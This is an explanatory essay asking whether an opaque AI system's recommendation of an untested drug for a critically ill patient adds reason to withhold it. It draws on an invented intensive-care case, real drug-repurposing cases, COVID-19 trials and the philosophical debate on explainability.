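# Withholding an untested treatment that an opaque AI system recommends for a critically ill patient

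## The question, a worked case and the terms

Doctors sometimes give a seriously ill patient a drug that nobody has tested against the patient's disease, usually because everything else has failed. The idea traditionally came from a person, such as a specialist who had seen a similar patient or a researcher with a theory of the disease. It can now come from software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems that rank thousands of drugs as possible treatments for a disease. Doctors have already treated patients on a computer's suggestion. Many of these AI systems learn their own rules from large datasets, so they can make recommendations that neither the doctor nor the system's makers can explain.

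A doctor may be uneasy about such a recommendation both because nobody can say why the system chose the drug and because nobody has shown that the drug works for this disease. These worries usually occur together and are easy to mistake for one.

### The patient and the three drugs

In this invented case, a woman is in intensive care with a rare inflammatory disease. Every recognised treatment has failed, and her doctors put her chance of survival at 20%. She is sedated most of the time, and her sister acts as her surrogate when she cannot decide for herself. An AI system scores about 4,000 drugs for her and ranks one first, but it gives no reason that anyone can follow.

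The case has three versions, which differ only in the drug at the top of the list.

- **Drug A** is an approved drug that doctors widely use for another disease. They know its doses and its common side effects, and the hospital pharmacy stocks it.
- **Drug B** is investigational, meaning that regulators have not yet approved it for any use. It has passed a first safety trial, in healthy volunteers.
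- **Drug C** is a molecule that no human has ever taken.

All three count as untested treatments, because no controlled study in humans has shown that any of them benefits patients with her illness. Her doctors can learn a good deal from Drug A's long record elsewhere about what it might do to her liver, but much less about whether it would save her.

Giving her drug A would be drug repurposing, which means using a drug developed for one disease to treat another. It would also be off-label use, a wider term that includes changing a drug's dose or form, such as giving an oral solution in place of a capsule, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. Off-label prescribing is ordinary medical practice. It accounts for more than half of all drug use in oncology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label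 Use of Prescription Drugs*.

She could receive Drug B only through compassionate use, which means giving an investigational drug as treatment outside a trial. The US scheme is called expanded access, and FDA's *Expanded Access* limits it to patients with a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Compassionate use* distinguishes compassionate use programmes from "named-patient" supply, in which a doctor obtains an unauthorised medicine directly from the manufacturer on the doctor's own responsibility. Both are compassionate use in the broad sense.

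### What makes the system opaque

An opaque system, commonly called a "black box", is one whose users, and often its makers, cannot say which features of a case produced its output, or how. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* notes that writers on the subject use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in varying and sometimes contradictory ways. Here, "interpretability" means the degree to which a person can follow how a system reached its output.

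Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish understanding how a system reaches its conclusions in general from understanding which features drove a single prediction. They point out that laboratory tests offer only the general kind. Staff know which chemical reactions lie behind a blood test, but they cannot explain an individual result in the way that some AI tools can explain a single prediction. The system in the invented case offers neither kind.

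Opacity also depends on the observer. Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025) observe in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* that the mechanisms behind traditional medical advice may be opaque to most patients too. But a patient can question the doctor who gave the advice. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) emphasise this difference between doctors and opaque AI systems in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*. A doctor who does not yet know why a patient got worse can go back through the notes and ask colleagues what they were thinking. Under what Ibrahim and Hudson call structural opacity, the design of the system blocks that inquiry.

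Instead of a full mathematical account of the system, Ibrahim and Hudson would accept the main clinical features behind its output, its reasoning in medical terms, and its known limits or error rates for patients like this one. Error rates are an odd fit in that list because they measure how often the system is right but don't explain why, and a completely opaque system could have very low ones.

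They belong under validation, which is evidence that a system's recommendations, or a treatment, do well when checked against real outcomes. The result can depend on where the checking happens. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at picking out high-risk patients from their X-rays, but its performance plummeted elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive care patients.

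Tan and colleagues report that only a fraction of AI models for intensive care have gone beyond initial design and validation to real-world evaluation. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 417 studies, lists insufficient prospective validation (testing on new patients as they arrive) among the main obstacles. The invented case does not specify how good the system's record is, because the right decision may depend on it.

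The doctors might look for a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a person or a tool produces afterwards. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, build a simplified approximation of the system and use it to estimate which inputs mattered. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these approximations can be unstable or unfaithful to the system, and that a clinician may mistake one for the system's actual computation. The doctors could also write an explanation themselves by looking up how drug A works and finding a link to inflammation. That might be a good argument for giving drug A, but it would not tell them why the system ranked drug A first.

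### Three kinds of ignorance

Nobody knows why the system chose the drug for this woman, or whether the drug helps patients with her illness. Nobody may know how the drug works in the body, either. Each of these gaps in knowledge can occur without the others, though people often confuse them.

*Not knowing why the system chose.* Gao and colleagues describe an AI system that advised doctors on two established forms of breathing support, high-flow oxygen through the nose and ventilation through a mask. Doctors understand how both work and have good evidence that both help patients in respiratory failure. If such a system gave its answer without reasons, the doctor would be in the dark about the choice and little else. (Across 1,261 intensive care encounters, treatment that matched the system's advice went with lower mortality risk. That is an association, and doctors may have departed from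 the advice more often in sicker patients.)

*Not knowing how the drug works.* Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because controlled trials have shown that it helps prevent relapse. Anyone can understand that reason for choosing it. Researchers still have not settled how lithium does this in the brain.

Doctors can understand how a drug works without knowing whether it helps patients. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave encainide and flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. They understood how the drugs acted on the heart's electrical signals, and anyone could follow their reasoning, which was that the drugs suppressed irregular beats and irregular beats were associated with sudden death. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with placebo, and more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

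US regulations also distinguish how a drug works from whether it benefits patients. The eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* places studies of a drug's mechanism in humans in the first phase of testing, and controlled studies of its effectiveness for a particular disease in the second.

In the invented case, "opacity" means not knowing why the system chose a drug. "Lack of testing" means not knowing whether the drug helps and, for drugs B and C, knowing little about whether it harms. How the drug works is a separate matter. Pharmacologists may thoroughly understand how drug A works and still have no idea why the system chose it over roughly 4,000 others.

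### How drugs go through trials

Before a new drug's first human trial in the United States, its developer must send the FDA animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and a study plan, which the agency has 30 days to review. *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, then describes three phases. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug the body tolerates and its acute side effects in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. About 70% of drugs advance. Phase 2 tests efficacy and side effects in up to several hundred people with the disease, for up to two years, and about 33% advance. Phase 3 tests whether the drug offers a benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and about 25–30% pass. The guide mentions two large controlled trials for approval, although the FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*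 (2026) sets out how a company can rely on one such trial and confirmatory evidence.

If the doctors in the invented case give the woman drug A and she lives, they will not know whether the drug saved her, since one in five patients like her would have lived without it. This is why the later trials need a comparison group. A controlled trial compares many patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not, preferably assigning them to the two groups at random.

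Drug A has been through all this for a different disease. Drug B looked safe enough in Phase 1 to continue, but on the FDA's rough figures only about 8–10% of such drugs go on to clear Phase 3 (33% multiplied by 25–30%). That figure is not the woman's chance of benefiting, because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, and a drug can succeed in a trial while helping only some of the people who take it. Drug C has not started Phase 1.

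### Who can withhold, and what the patient still receives

Withholding means not starting a treatment that someone could give. A doctor who never mentions the treatment, a hospital that turns down a request for it and a regulator that forbids its use are all withholding it.

Who holds that power depends on the drug. For drug A, it is mainly the doctor, along with any hospital committee that controls unusual prescriptions. The manufacturer has little say because the pharmacy already has the drug. The FDA has not judged drug A safe and effective for her disease, but it does not stop a doctor from prescribing it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the agency has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine.

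More parties can block access to Drug B. The FDA tells patients to have their doctor ask the company for the drug, and the company may refuse. An ethics committee, which US hospitals call an institutional review board, normally reviews the request too. The FDA can also refuse, but it allows the vast majority of expanded-access requests to proceed, so a refusal is more likely to come from someone else. All of these parties can also block access to Drug C, and someone would first have to make it in a form fit for human use.

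If any of them withholds the drug, the rest of the woman's care continues. She still gets a ventilator if she needs one, drugs to maintain her blood pressure, dialysis if her kidneys fail and treatment for infections. She should also receive palliative care, which relieves pain, breathlessness and distress and supports her family. It can begin while doctors are still trying to cure her, whether or not she gets the new drug.

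The 20% estimate assumes she receives all this care. So she has a one-in-five chance of surviving without the drug, and giving it could take that chance away. Giving the drug raises her expected survival only if its chance of working is above a threshold, called the break-even probability. This threshold is higher for a more dangerous drug, and her doctors know far less about the danger of drug C than of drug A.

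### The exact question

Does the opacity of the recommendation add a reason to refuse the drug, beyond the reason that the lack of testing already supplies?

Suppose instead that a specialist proposes drug A for the same woman. The specialist has no trial evidence either, but can say why she thinks it might work. If the doctors would accept the suggestion from her but refuse it from the system, the lack of testing cannot explain the difference, because the drug is untested in both cases.

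Opacity may matter only because it withholds evidence. A colleague could check the specialist's reasons and find that they fit what is known of the disease, or that they rest on a misread laboratory result, and either finding should change the estimate of whether the drug will work. On this view, an explanation is valuable because it improves the odds of a good decision, and a strong enough record of success could in principle make up for not having one.

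Ibrahim and Hudson argue that clinicians also owe patients an account of how they reached a decision, above all after harm, and that a system's good average performance does not meet that obligation. They therefore presume against using systems in high-risk care that foreseeably leave clinicians unable to give such an account, though they do not say that opacity always rules a system out. In their example, an opaque triage system rates a woman with sepsis as low risk, and she waits for care that she needed. In the invented case, by contrast, the system proposes a treatment for the patient in intensive care after the recognised ones have run out, and the doctors' distrust of the system might leave her without it.

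## Cases in which a computer proposed the treatment

The closest real counterpart to the woman in intensive care is a Canadian surgeon who fell ill at 47 with idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease. In this rare disorder the immune system overproduces inflammatory proteins, and several organs can fail at once. The only approved drug, siltuximab, blocks one of these proteins, interleukin-6 (IL-6). It works in 40–50% of patients, according to Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

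The surgeon had already received IL-6 blockers, chemotherapy, a transplant of his own stem cells and several other drugs. At 50 he was preparing for hospice care. His haematologist, Luke Chen, made a last-ditch call to David Fajgenbaum, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who has the same disease and controls it with a repurposed drug (Greco, 2025, *Chasing EveryCure*). Fajgenbaum's laboratory had found that some Castleman patients had high levels of another inflammatory protein, tumour necrosis factor (TNF). Its machine-learning system had picked out adalimumab, a common arthritis drug that blocks TNF.

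### How the system scored the drugs

The system, called KGML-xDTD, starts from a knowledge graph, a map of medical facts in which each point stands for a drug, gene, disease or other concept, and each line for a recorded relationship between two of them. In *Every Cure* (Marrs-Riggs and Roche, 2025), Fajgenbaum gives the example of a line that joins Castleman disease to IL-6 because patients have too much of it. The graph used to propose the surgeon's treatment had about 3.7 million points and 18.3 million lines, taken from 70 public sources.

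Software then converts each point into a list of numbers that summarises the concept and its surroundings on the map. Drugs with similar connections get similar lists. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on pairs of drugs and diseases. In some pairs the drug was known to treat the disease, and in others it was known not to. The trained forest can give any other pair a score between 0 and 1.

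A high score means that the pair looks like the known successes. A score of 0.84 does not mean that 84 patients in 100 would improve.

Every Cure, the non-profit that Fajgenbaum co-founded, now scores around 4,000 drugs against 18,000 diseases. Producing the roughly 75 million scores takes about 17 hours. With so many pairs, even a good system will turn up many false leads. If it wrongly gave high scores to only 1% of the 4,000 drugs for one disease, the doctor would have 40 useless candidates near the top of the list.

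The conference poster *A translational approach to identifying and targeting TNF signaling* (Mumau, Irvine and colleagues, 2023) includes part of the ranking for Castleman disease. Adalimumab had the highest score among the new suggestions, 0.8374. Rituximab, which doctors already prescribed often for the disease, scored 0.8339, and certolizumab pegol, another TNF blocker, scored 0.8261. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn used an AI tool matched a patient’s rare disease* gives scores of 0.87 and 0.89 for the known treatments.

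A lead of 0.0035 is too small to justify choosing adalimumab over rituximab. The fact that two of the top three drugs block TNF is more informative. But sarilumab ranked 253rd on the same list, with a score of 0.7473, even though it blocks the IL-6 receptor and blocking IL-6 is the only approved approach to the disease.

### What supported adalimumab besides the score

Chen could check the ranking against laboratory evidence. Mumau and colleagues had compared blood from 26 patients with blood from 15 healthy people and found more TNF signalling in the patients. In another experiment, they stimulated a type of immune cell, the naive CD4+ T cell, from ten patients and ten healthy donors. They found that 43% of the patients' cells produced TNF, compared with 17% of the donors' cells. The TNF gene was also 31 times as active in such cells from patients as in those from healthy people, though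 that comparison involved only three patients and two healthy people.

Even without the computer's recommendation, these findings gave a reason to try a TNF blocker. They didn't prove that TNF was driving the disease, because very sick people have many abnormal proteins in their blood, some of which result from the illness.

The system also produced a kind of explanation. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a survey of knowledge graphs in medicine, describes KGML-xDTD as a predictor combined with a separate explainer, which searches the graph for a path that could link the drug to the disease. For adalimumab, it found a path through IL-6, several related proteins and CD4, a marker of the T cells that the laboratory had studied. This explanation is post hoc. The random forest had produced the score by other means, so the path shows how adalimumab might work but not why it outscored rituximab.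 Still, a biologist can check a proposed path against experiments, and in this case the experiments partly supported it.

Doctors also knew adalimumab and its most serious common danger, infection, well. Regulators had approved the drug for rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease and psoriasis. It resembles drug A in the invented case. Its safety for this man was less certain than one would expect from its label, because he was already taking other drugs that act on the immune system.

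Chen told Greco that he had never considered a TNF blocker, since much stronger drugs had failed, and that he did not expect much. The patient began to improve within three days of the first infusion. His blood results and organ function recovered within 60 days, and when the letter appeared he had been in remission for 22 months, his longest since diagnosis. "I'm alive today because of it," he said in AARP's *How AI Is Repurposing Existing Drugs as New Remedies*, which names him as Allen Jones.

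The new drug may well have caused the patient's remission. He had relapsed five times on other regimens, and Chen says that earlier treatments had worked for only a few months. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a remission of nearly two years that began just after he started the new drug. But he stayed on his previous drugs, so the combination may be responsible.

The case is much weaker evidence for following an unexplained recommendation. The laboratory results would have pointed to TNF even without the ranking. If Chen, whose own expectations were low, had seen only the ranking, he would have had little more than a list of nearly tied scores.

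### Joseph Coates and the myeloma drugs

Joseph Coates, of Washington State, has POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder that damages the nerves and other organs. In January 2024 his heart was enlarged, his kidneys were failing and his doctors were about to send him to hospice care. His partner contacted Fajgenbaum. Coates then received a combination of drugs, improved within days, became well enough for a stem cell transplant and went into remission.

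Accounts differ on who devised the combination. Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* describes a mixture of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids "generated by an AI model". Penn Medicine's *From No Hope to a Life Saved by Artificial Intelligence* states only that a combination "was determined", without identifying who determined it. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a single medication.

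Fajgenbaum's own description, in AAMCNews' *This doctor saved his own life* (2024), is the best evidence because he was there and describes the steps. His team looked through its scores and found drugs that had worked in a similar disease, multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells (the white blood cells that make antibodies). He then phoned Coates's doctor over the weekend and argued for trying three myeloma drugs, and the doctor agreed after a long conversation. Fajgenbaum gave a similar account in Bio.News' *I am BIO Podcast*, where he said the match was based on the similarity between POEMS and another disease.

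So the model supplied scores for individual drugs, and people almost certainly put the combination together. Fajgenbaum describes software that scores one drug against one disease at a time, a calculation that does not produce a three-drug regimen.

The idea was also less new than the headlines suggest. POEMS, like myeloma, is a disorder of plasma cells, so a haematologist could see why myeloma drugs might help. Cleveland Clinic's *POEMS rare often misdiagnosed and disabling if not properly treated* explains that doctors already give such drugs, including lenalidomide, bortezomib and dexamethasone, to POEMS patients who cannot tolerate a transplant. Their side effects were well known from myeloma, although a man with failing kidneys would have been less able to withstand them.

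The transplant also makes the outcome harder to interpret. In a series of 59 POEMS patients who had one, more than 90% responded, and after five years 75% were alive and their disease had not progressed. The drugs may have saved Coates by getting him to the transplant, and the transplant may explain much of the remission that followed. In January 2024 he seems to have lacked a doctor who thought it was worth treating him again, so Fajgenbaum's telephone call may have mattered as much as the scores.

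### Baricitinib, hydroxychloroquine and the value of a good reason

Neither the surgeon nor Coates had a comparison group. The best-tested suggestion of this kind is baricitinib for COVID-19.

In February 2020 Peter Richardson of BenevolentAI, a London company, and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* proposing baricitinib, an approved drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for Covid-19. They used the company's knowledge graph but directed the search themselves. They reasoned that the virus probably enters lung cells by a route that depends on the protein AAK1, so they looked for drugs that block AAK1. Of the 378 compounds they found, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked AAK1 strongly. The researchers ruled out some of the six because the doses needed would have been toxic. Baricitinib remained plausible at ordinary doses, and it also reduces inflammation.

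Anyone with the right training could follow this argument, but the graph was harder to inspect. *Healthcare Knowledge Graph Construction* (2022), a survey of such systems, criticizes the lack of a detailed account of how BenevolentAI built its graph and the use of a case study as the only evaluation.

Doctors had reason to worry about safety, because baricitinib suppresses part of the immune system and these patients had a dangerous infection. They could not tell from its record in arthritis whether giving it was wise, so researchers ran trials. COV-BARRIER compared baricitinib with placebo in hospital patients, with a small additional group already on ventilators. RECOVERY, a very large British trial, compared it with usual care.

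RECOVERY also tested hydroxychloroquine, which people rather than a computer had proposed, on grounds that seemed at least as good. The drug slowed the virus in laboratory cells, and doctors had decades of experience using it for malaria and lupus. Many gave it to COVID-19 patients before any large trial had reported results.

| Trial | Drug | Deaths within 28 days with the drug | Deaths within 28 days without it |
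|---|---|---|---|
| COV-BARRIER, main group | Baricitinib | 62 of 764 (8%) | 100 of 761 (13%) |
| COV-BARRIER, patients on ventilators | Baricitinib | 20 of 51 (39%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| RECOVERY | Baricitinib | 514 of 4,148 (12%) | 546 of 4,008 (14%) |
| RECOVERY | Hydroxychloroquine | 421 of 1,561 (27%) | 790 of 3,155 (25%) |

Baricitinib saved lives, though the size of the benefit is less certain than the COV-BARRIER figures suggest. That trial missed its main goal of reducing the share of patients who got worse or died. The effect in RECOVERY was smaller, perhaps because nearly all its patients were already taking a steroid. The RECOVERY researchers pooled nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs and found that the drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth.

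Hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The death rate was slightly higher among patients who took it, which could be due to chance, but patients who were not on a ventilator at the start were more likely to need one or die if they took the drug.

The comparison counts against the view that a treatment is safe to try if doctors can follow the reason for it. Doctors understood the case for hydroxychloroquine, but the drug didn't work. Even baricitinib may have worked for a different reason from the one first proposed. Richardson and colleagues suggested it because they thought it could keep the virus out of cells, whereas most specialists now credit its effect on inflammation. Their explanation was still useful because it gave researchers something definite to test and persuaded them that a trial was worth running, but it was a poor guide to the trial's result.

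One success and one failure can't show whether computers or people make better suggestions. People also proposed dexamethasone for COVID-19, and it saved lives in the RECOVERY trial.

### When the advice was bad

Unlike the systems above, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments that doctors already used. IBM trained it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals around the world.

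In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the medical news outlet *STAT* that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented patients and a few specialists' preferences, with little use of real patients' records. In one example, it suggested a regimen containing bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although that drug carries a warning about bleeding. Sloan Kettering responded that this was a test with a hypothetical patient. The report did not identify anyone whom the system had harmed.

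Watson's recommendations came from its training by specialists, but it displayed published evidence beside them, which made them look like reasoned conclusions. A doctor could check whether the cited studies existed and still not learn why Watson had ranked one regimen above another.

S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues, at a hospital in Bengaluru, found in 2018 that Watson's breast cancer advice matched that of their own specialists in 93% of 638 cases. The study measured agreement with doctors, so its apparently good result doesn't show that patients did well. This kind of check can't help the woman in intensive care, because there is no accepted treatment on which the specialists and the system could agree.

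Patients now get such advice directly from chatbots. In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, a man named Brown describes setting up AI agents to act as his own team of specialists. He has AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal plasma cells produce a protein that builds up in the organs. His oncologist had recommended the standard four-drug regimen. According to MDLinx's *The patient-built AI that changed a myeloma treatment plan*, he instead takes daratumumab with venetoclax, an off-label combination that has not been through full trials.

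Brown consulted several specialists before he changed course, and nothing suggests that the change harmed him. He is also the founder of CureWise, an app based on his tool, so he is not a neutral witness. His choice was riskier than the surgeon's in one important way, because the surgeon had run out of established treatments when he took adalimumab, while Brown gave up a standard regimen to follow his plan. If the suggestion was poor, he lost the benefit of treatment that doctors already knew to work.

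Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a clearer case of harm in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet, not to avoid treatment for a disease. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he spent three weeks there with bromide poisoning and psychosis. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they had only his account of what the chatbot advised. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, its answers included bromide.

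No one checked the chatbot's answer before the man took bromide. A pharmacist could have quickly stopped him, because textbooks describe bromide's toxicity. In the Castleman and POEMS cases, several doctors considered the suggested treatment before the patient received it.

### Vitamin B6 for a woman with seizures

Some suggestions are so safe that doctors need very little evidence to try them. Hindustan Times relayed a *Sunday Times* story about Ann Patrick, a woman in her late seventies with Parkinson's disease. She was in hospital in Nottingham with continuous seizures that her doctors struggled to explain. Her muscle tissue was breaking down, and staff told her family she was close to death.

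Her son Edward, an anaesthetist, entered her symptoms, scans and test results into an AI tool. It suggested that her Parkinson's medication had left her short of vitamin B6. He told the medical team, who gave her the vitamin through a drip, and the seizures stopped almost immediately. She has not needed to go back into hospital.

While Edward was driving to the hospital, his brother had texted him suggesting a vitamin deficiency, so the tool was not the only source of the idea. The tool may have narrowed this down to B6 and the medication, which would be a real contribution, but a report based on the son's account cannot show what he would have thought of without it.

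The team could also easily check the suggestion without knowing how the software had reached it. Certain Parkinson's drugs are known to lower vitamin B6, a severe shortage is a known cause of seizures, and doctors can measure the vitamin in the blood. Strictly speaking, the software proposed an overlooked diagnosis, and the treatment followed because vitamin B6 is the usual remedy for a shortage of it.

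High doses over many months can damage the nerves, but a short course carries little risk. If the tool had been wrong, Patrick would have lost almost nothing, as long as her doctors kept looking for other causes while treating her. In the invented case, however, a wrong guess about drug C could kill the woman.

### What a single recovery can prove

A recovery can be persuasive evidence that a treatment worked for one patient. Patrick's continuous seizures stopped almost as soon as doctors gave the vitamin, and a known mechanism would explain it. The surgeon's remission is a little less clear, since Castleman disease comes and goes. Coates had several drugs and then a transplant, so his case is the weakest evidence of what any single drug did.

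It is much harder to learn from such cases how often a computer's suggestions work. Suppose that doctors give a harmless but useless drug to ten patients, each with the same 20% chance of survival as the woman in intensive care. The chance that at least one of them survives is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A survivor's doctor has a remarkable story to publish. The doctors of the patients who died have little to report, because everyone expected those deaths. A reader who sees only the published case will think that the drug works.

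Publication bias affects reports of single patients especially badly. A trial has a fixed list of participants, so its researchers have to account for the people who did not improve. Nobody keeps such a list of the patients who received a drug because a computer suggested it. Fajgenbaum told Marrs-Riggs and Roche that his team works harder because of the patients it cannot help, but he did not say how many there were.

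Weintraub's *How a Supercomputer Named Dr. Crusher Perfected Cancer Treatments for 21 Patients* describes a group at Mount Sinai in New York that used AI to match existing cancer drugs to 21 people with treatment-resistant multiple myeloma. Sixteen of them had positive results. This is better evidence than 16 separate success stories because the total includes the five failures. But there was no comparison group, and a positive response in myeloma does not always mean a longer life.

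Publicity can make weak evidence look stronger. Penn Medicine's *Terminally Ill Patient ‘Cured’ of Immune Illness After AI IDs Drug* calls the surgeon's treatment a "clinical trial", but it consisted of one man receiving a drug off-label. A real trial may never happen. Chen estimates that it would cost tens of millions of dollars, for a drug that fewer than 100 Castleman patients a year in North America would take.

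The successes show that a computer can suggest a useful drug that an experienced specialist had not considered, as Chen admits happened with adalimumab. But they are a poor precedent for obeying a system that gives no reasons. In each case, the treatment was already in medical use and its main dangers were known, as would be true of drug A for the woman in intensive care. Doctors could also find a medical argument for the treatment that did not depend on the software. The woman's doctors would still have to look for such an argument, and they might not find one.

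## What an unexplained recommendation leaves the doctor unable to know

Suppose the woman's doctors look for a medical argument for the drug and find none. They then know that the system ranked the drug first, but they have no idea why.

Many writers on medical ethics think a doctor should not act on an unexplained AI recommendation. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case against this view in 2019. He pointed out that doctors have always used treatments that nobody could explain, and argued that insisting on explanations from AI systems could lead to deaths.

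### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

London begins by noting that doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they still cannot say how lithium steadies a patient's mood. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) collects further examples from other writers, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy. Hardly anyone thinks doctors should have withheld these treatments until someone could explain how they worked.

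His next premise concerns what made the treatments acceptable. Doctors had good evidence that patients got better on them.

Explanations of why a treatment should work have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Oncologists had a plausible theory for giving women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, but that treatment also harmed patients. Most drugs that enter development fail, although someone had a theory of why each should work.

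London concludes that in medicine, careful testing gives better assurance than an explanation does. He accepts that engineering is different, because engineers know enough about materials and loads to explain why a bridge will stand. Researchers can test an opaque AI system too, by comparing its answers with known outcomes. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a hospital that rejects a more accurate opaque system for one that people can follow will miss more diagnoses.

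Hatherley and colleagues concede that the comparison with everyday treatments is a powerful objection to banning opaque systems altogether. They reply that accuracy alone doesn't improve patients' health, because doctors may ignore or misread the output of a system they don't understand. A slightly less accurate system that they do understand could therefore do patients more good. This is a sensible argument about which software a hospital should buy, but it is less useful to the woman's doctors, who already have a recommendation and must decide whether to follow it.

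In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, about fairness. They argue that when a system decides who gets a donated liver, the patients who lose out are entitled to know why. In this case, the pharmacy has drug A in stock, so giving it to the woman deprives no other patient.

### What a doctor who prescribes lithium does know

The philosopher Berman Chan bases his reply to London on the difference between not knowing how lithium works and not knowing why a system chose drug A.

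Chan (2023) accepts in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that a psychiatrist cannot explain what lithium does in the brain. But she knows her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up the trials to find out how old the participants were, how many were women and how many improved. These facts are her reasons for giving lithium to this patient. An opaque system might give a doctor a probability of success, but the doctor would not know which facts about the patient had raised or lowered it. Even a list of the age groups and ethnic groups in the system's data would not show whether age or ethnicity had affected the answer.

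Chan accepts that once the system has named a drug, the doctor can look up the drug's trials and prescribe it based on those. He calls this using the system as a "co-pilot" and compares it to using a spellchecker, whose user can see that the suggested spelling is right without knowing how the program found it. The treatment of the Canadian surgeon with Castleman disease was partly like this, because his haematologist could check adalimumab against laboratory findings.

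The woman's case is harder, and Chan describes a situation almost exactly like it. An opaque system is most attractive when it finds something doctors could not have found, but in that case the drug's published trials will concern some other illness. Her doctors can read every arthritis trial of drug A and learn how often it relieves arthritis, but they still will not know why anyone would give it to her. Chan thinks doctors should generally not act on such advice, though he makes an exception for patients in dire straits.

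He is right that lithium is a bad comparison for an opaque recommendation. But most of what the psychiatrist knows about lithium comes from trials. If somebody had tested drug A on patients with the woman's disease, her doctors would know the same sort of thing about it, even if nobody could tell why the system had picked it. So lithium and drug A differ mainly because drug A has not been through trials.

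Part of Chan's point still holds. The doctors do not know which facts about the woman counted towards the ranking. If one of those facts turns out to be wrong, or if the system lacked an important one, they cannot tell whether the recommendation should change.

### Trust in a process with good results

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) discuss when a doctor may trust a computer's result without being able to follow how it was produced. They defend "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a computer's result if it came from a process that usually gives trustworthy results. In their example of an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses, the staff need not follow the calculation as long as they have good grounds for thinking that the system usually gets doses right.

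Durán and Jongsma list four sources of such grounds:

- checks of the system's output against known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or is a by-product of how someone built it
- the system's history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

In their view, post-hoc explanation tools do not remove the need for such grounds, because the tools may be as hard to inspect as the opaque systems they explain.

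Even a reliable result does not determine what a doctor should do. In another of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups trust the forecast and want to keep the baby safe.

Durán and Jongsma also hold that a doctor is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. Taken literally, this would rule out drug A and most last-ditch treatments that human specialists propose, since few of those are *likely* to work. The standard suits routine care better than the care of a patient who has run out of recognised treatments, for whom a modest chance of benefit might be worth taking.

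### Why accuracy on known pairs is weak evidence about a new one

London's argument depends on testing, and he would limit an AI system to the specific tasks on which researchers have checked its accuracy. He also warns that a system can find a reliable pattern in data without finding a cause that doctors can use. His argument does not support giving a patient an untested drug merely because an accurate system ranked it first.

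An unexplained recommendation could still support the drug indirectly, if the system had proved good at picking untested drugs. Developers usually test a drug-ranking system on known drugs and diseases. They hide some of the drug-disease pairs in which the drug is known to work, train the system on the rest, and check whether it ranks the hidden pairs highly. A good result shows that the system has learned something about drugs and diseases, but it's much weaker evidence that the system is right about the recommended drug.

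Researchers have usually been writing about a successful drug-disease pair for years. Even after developers hide the direct link, the data may contain other traces of that work, such as proteins that researchers studied only because the drug helped. A pair that nobody has thought of has fewer such traces. Developers can reduce this problem by training a system on data up to a certain year and then checking whether it gave high rankings to the drugs that succeeded later, although this test includes only pairs that someone thought worth trying.

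The difficulty of the test also depends on which failures it includes. Most drugs have never been tried against most diseases, so there are few proven failures to learn from, and developers often fill the gap with random drug-disease pairs. Telling a proven arthritis drug from a random antifungal is much easier than telling it from another anti-inflammatory drug that looks just as promising but doesn't work.

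Few new pairs of drug and disease work. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test contains 100 pairs that work and 100 that don't, and the system marks 90 of the first group and 5 of the second as promising. Then 90 of the 95 promising pairs, or about 95%, work.

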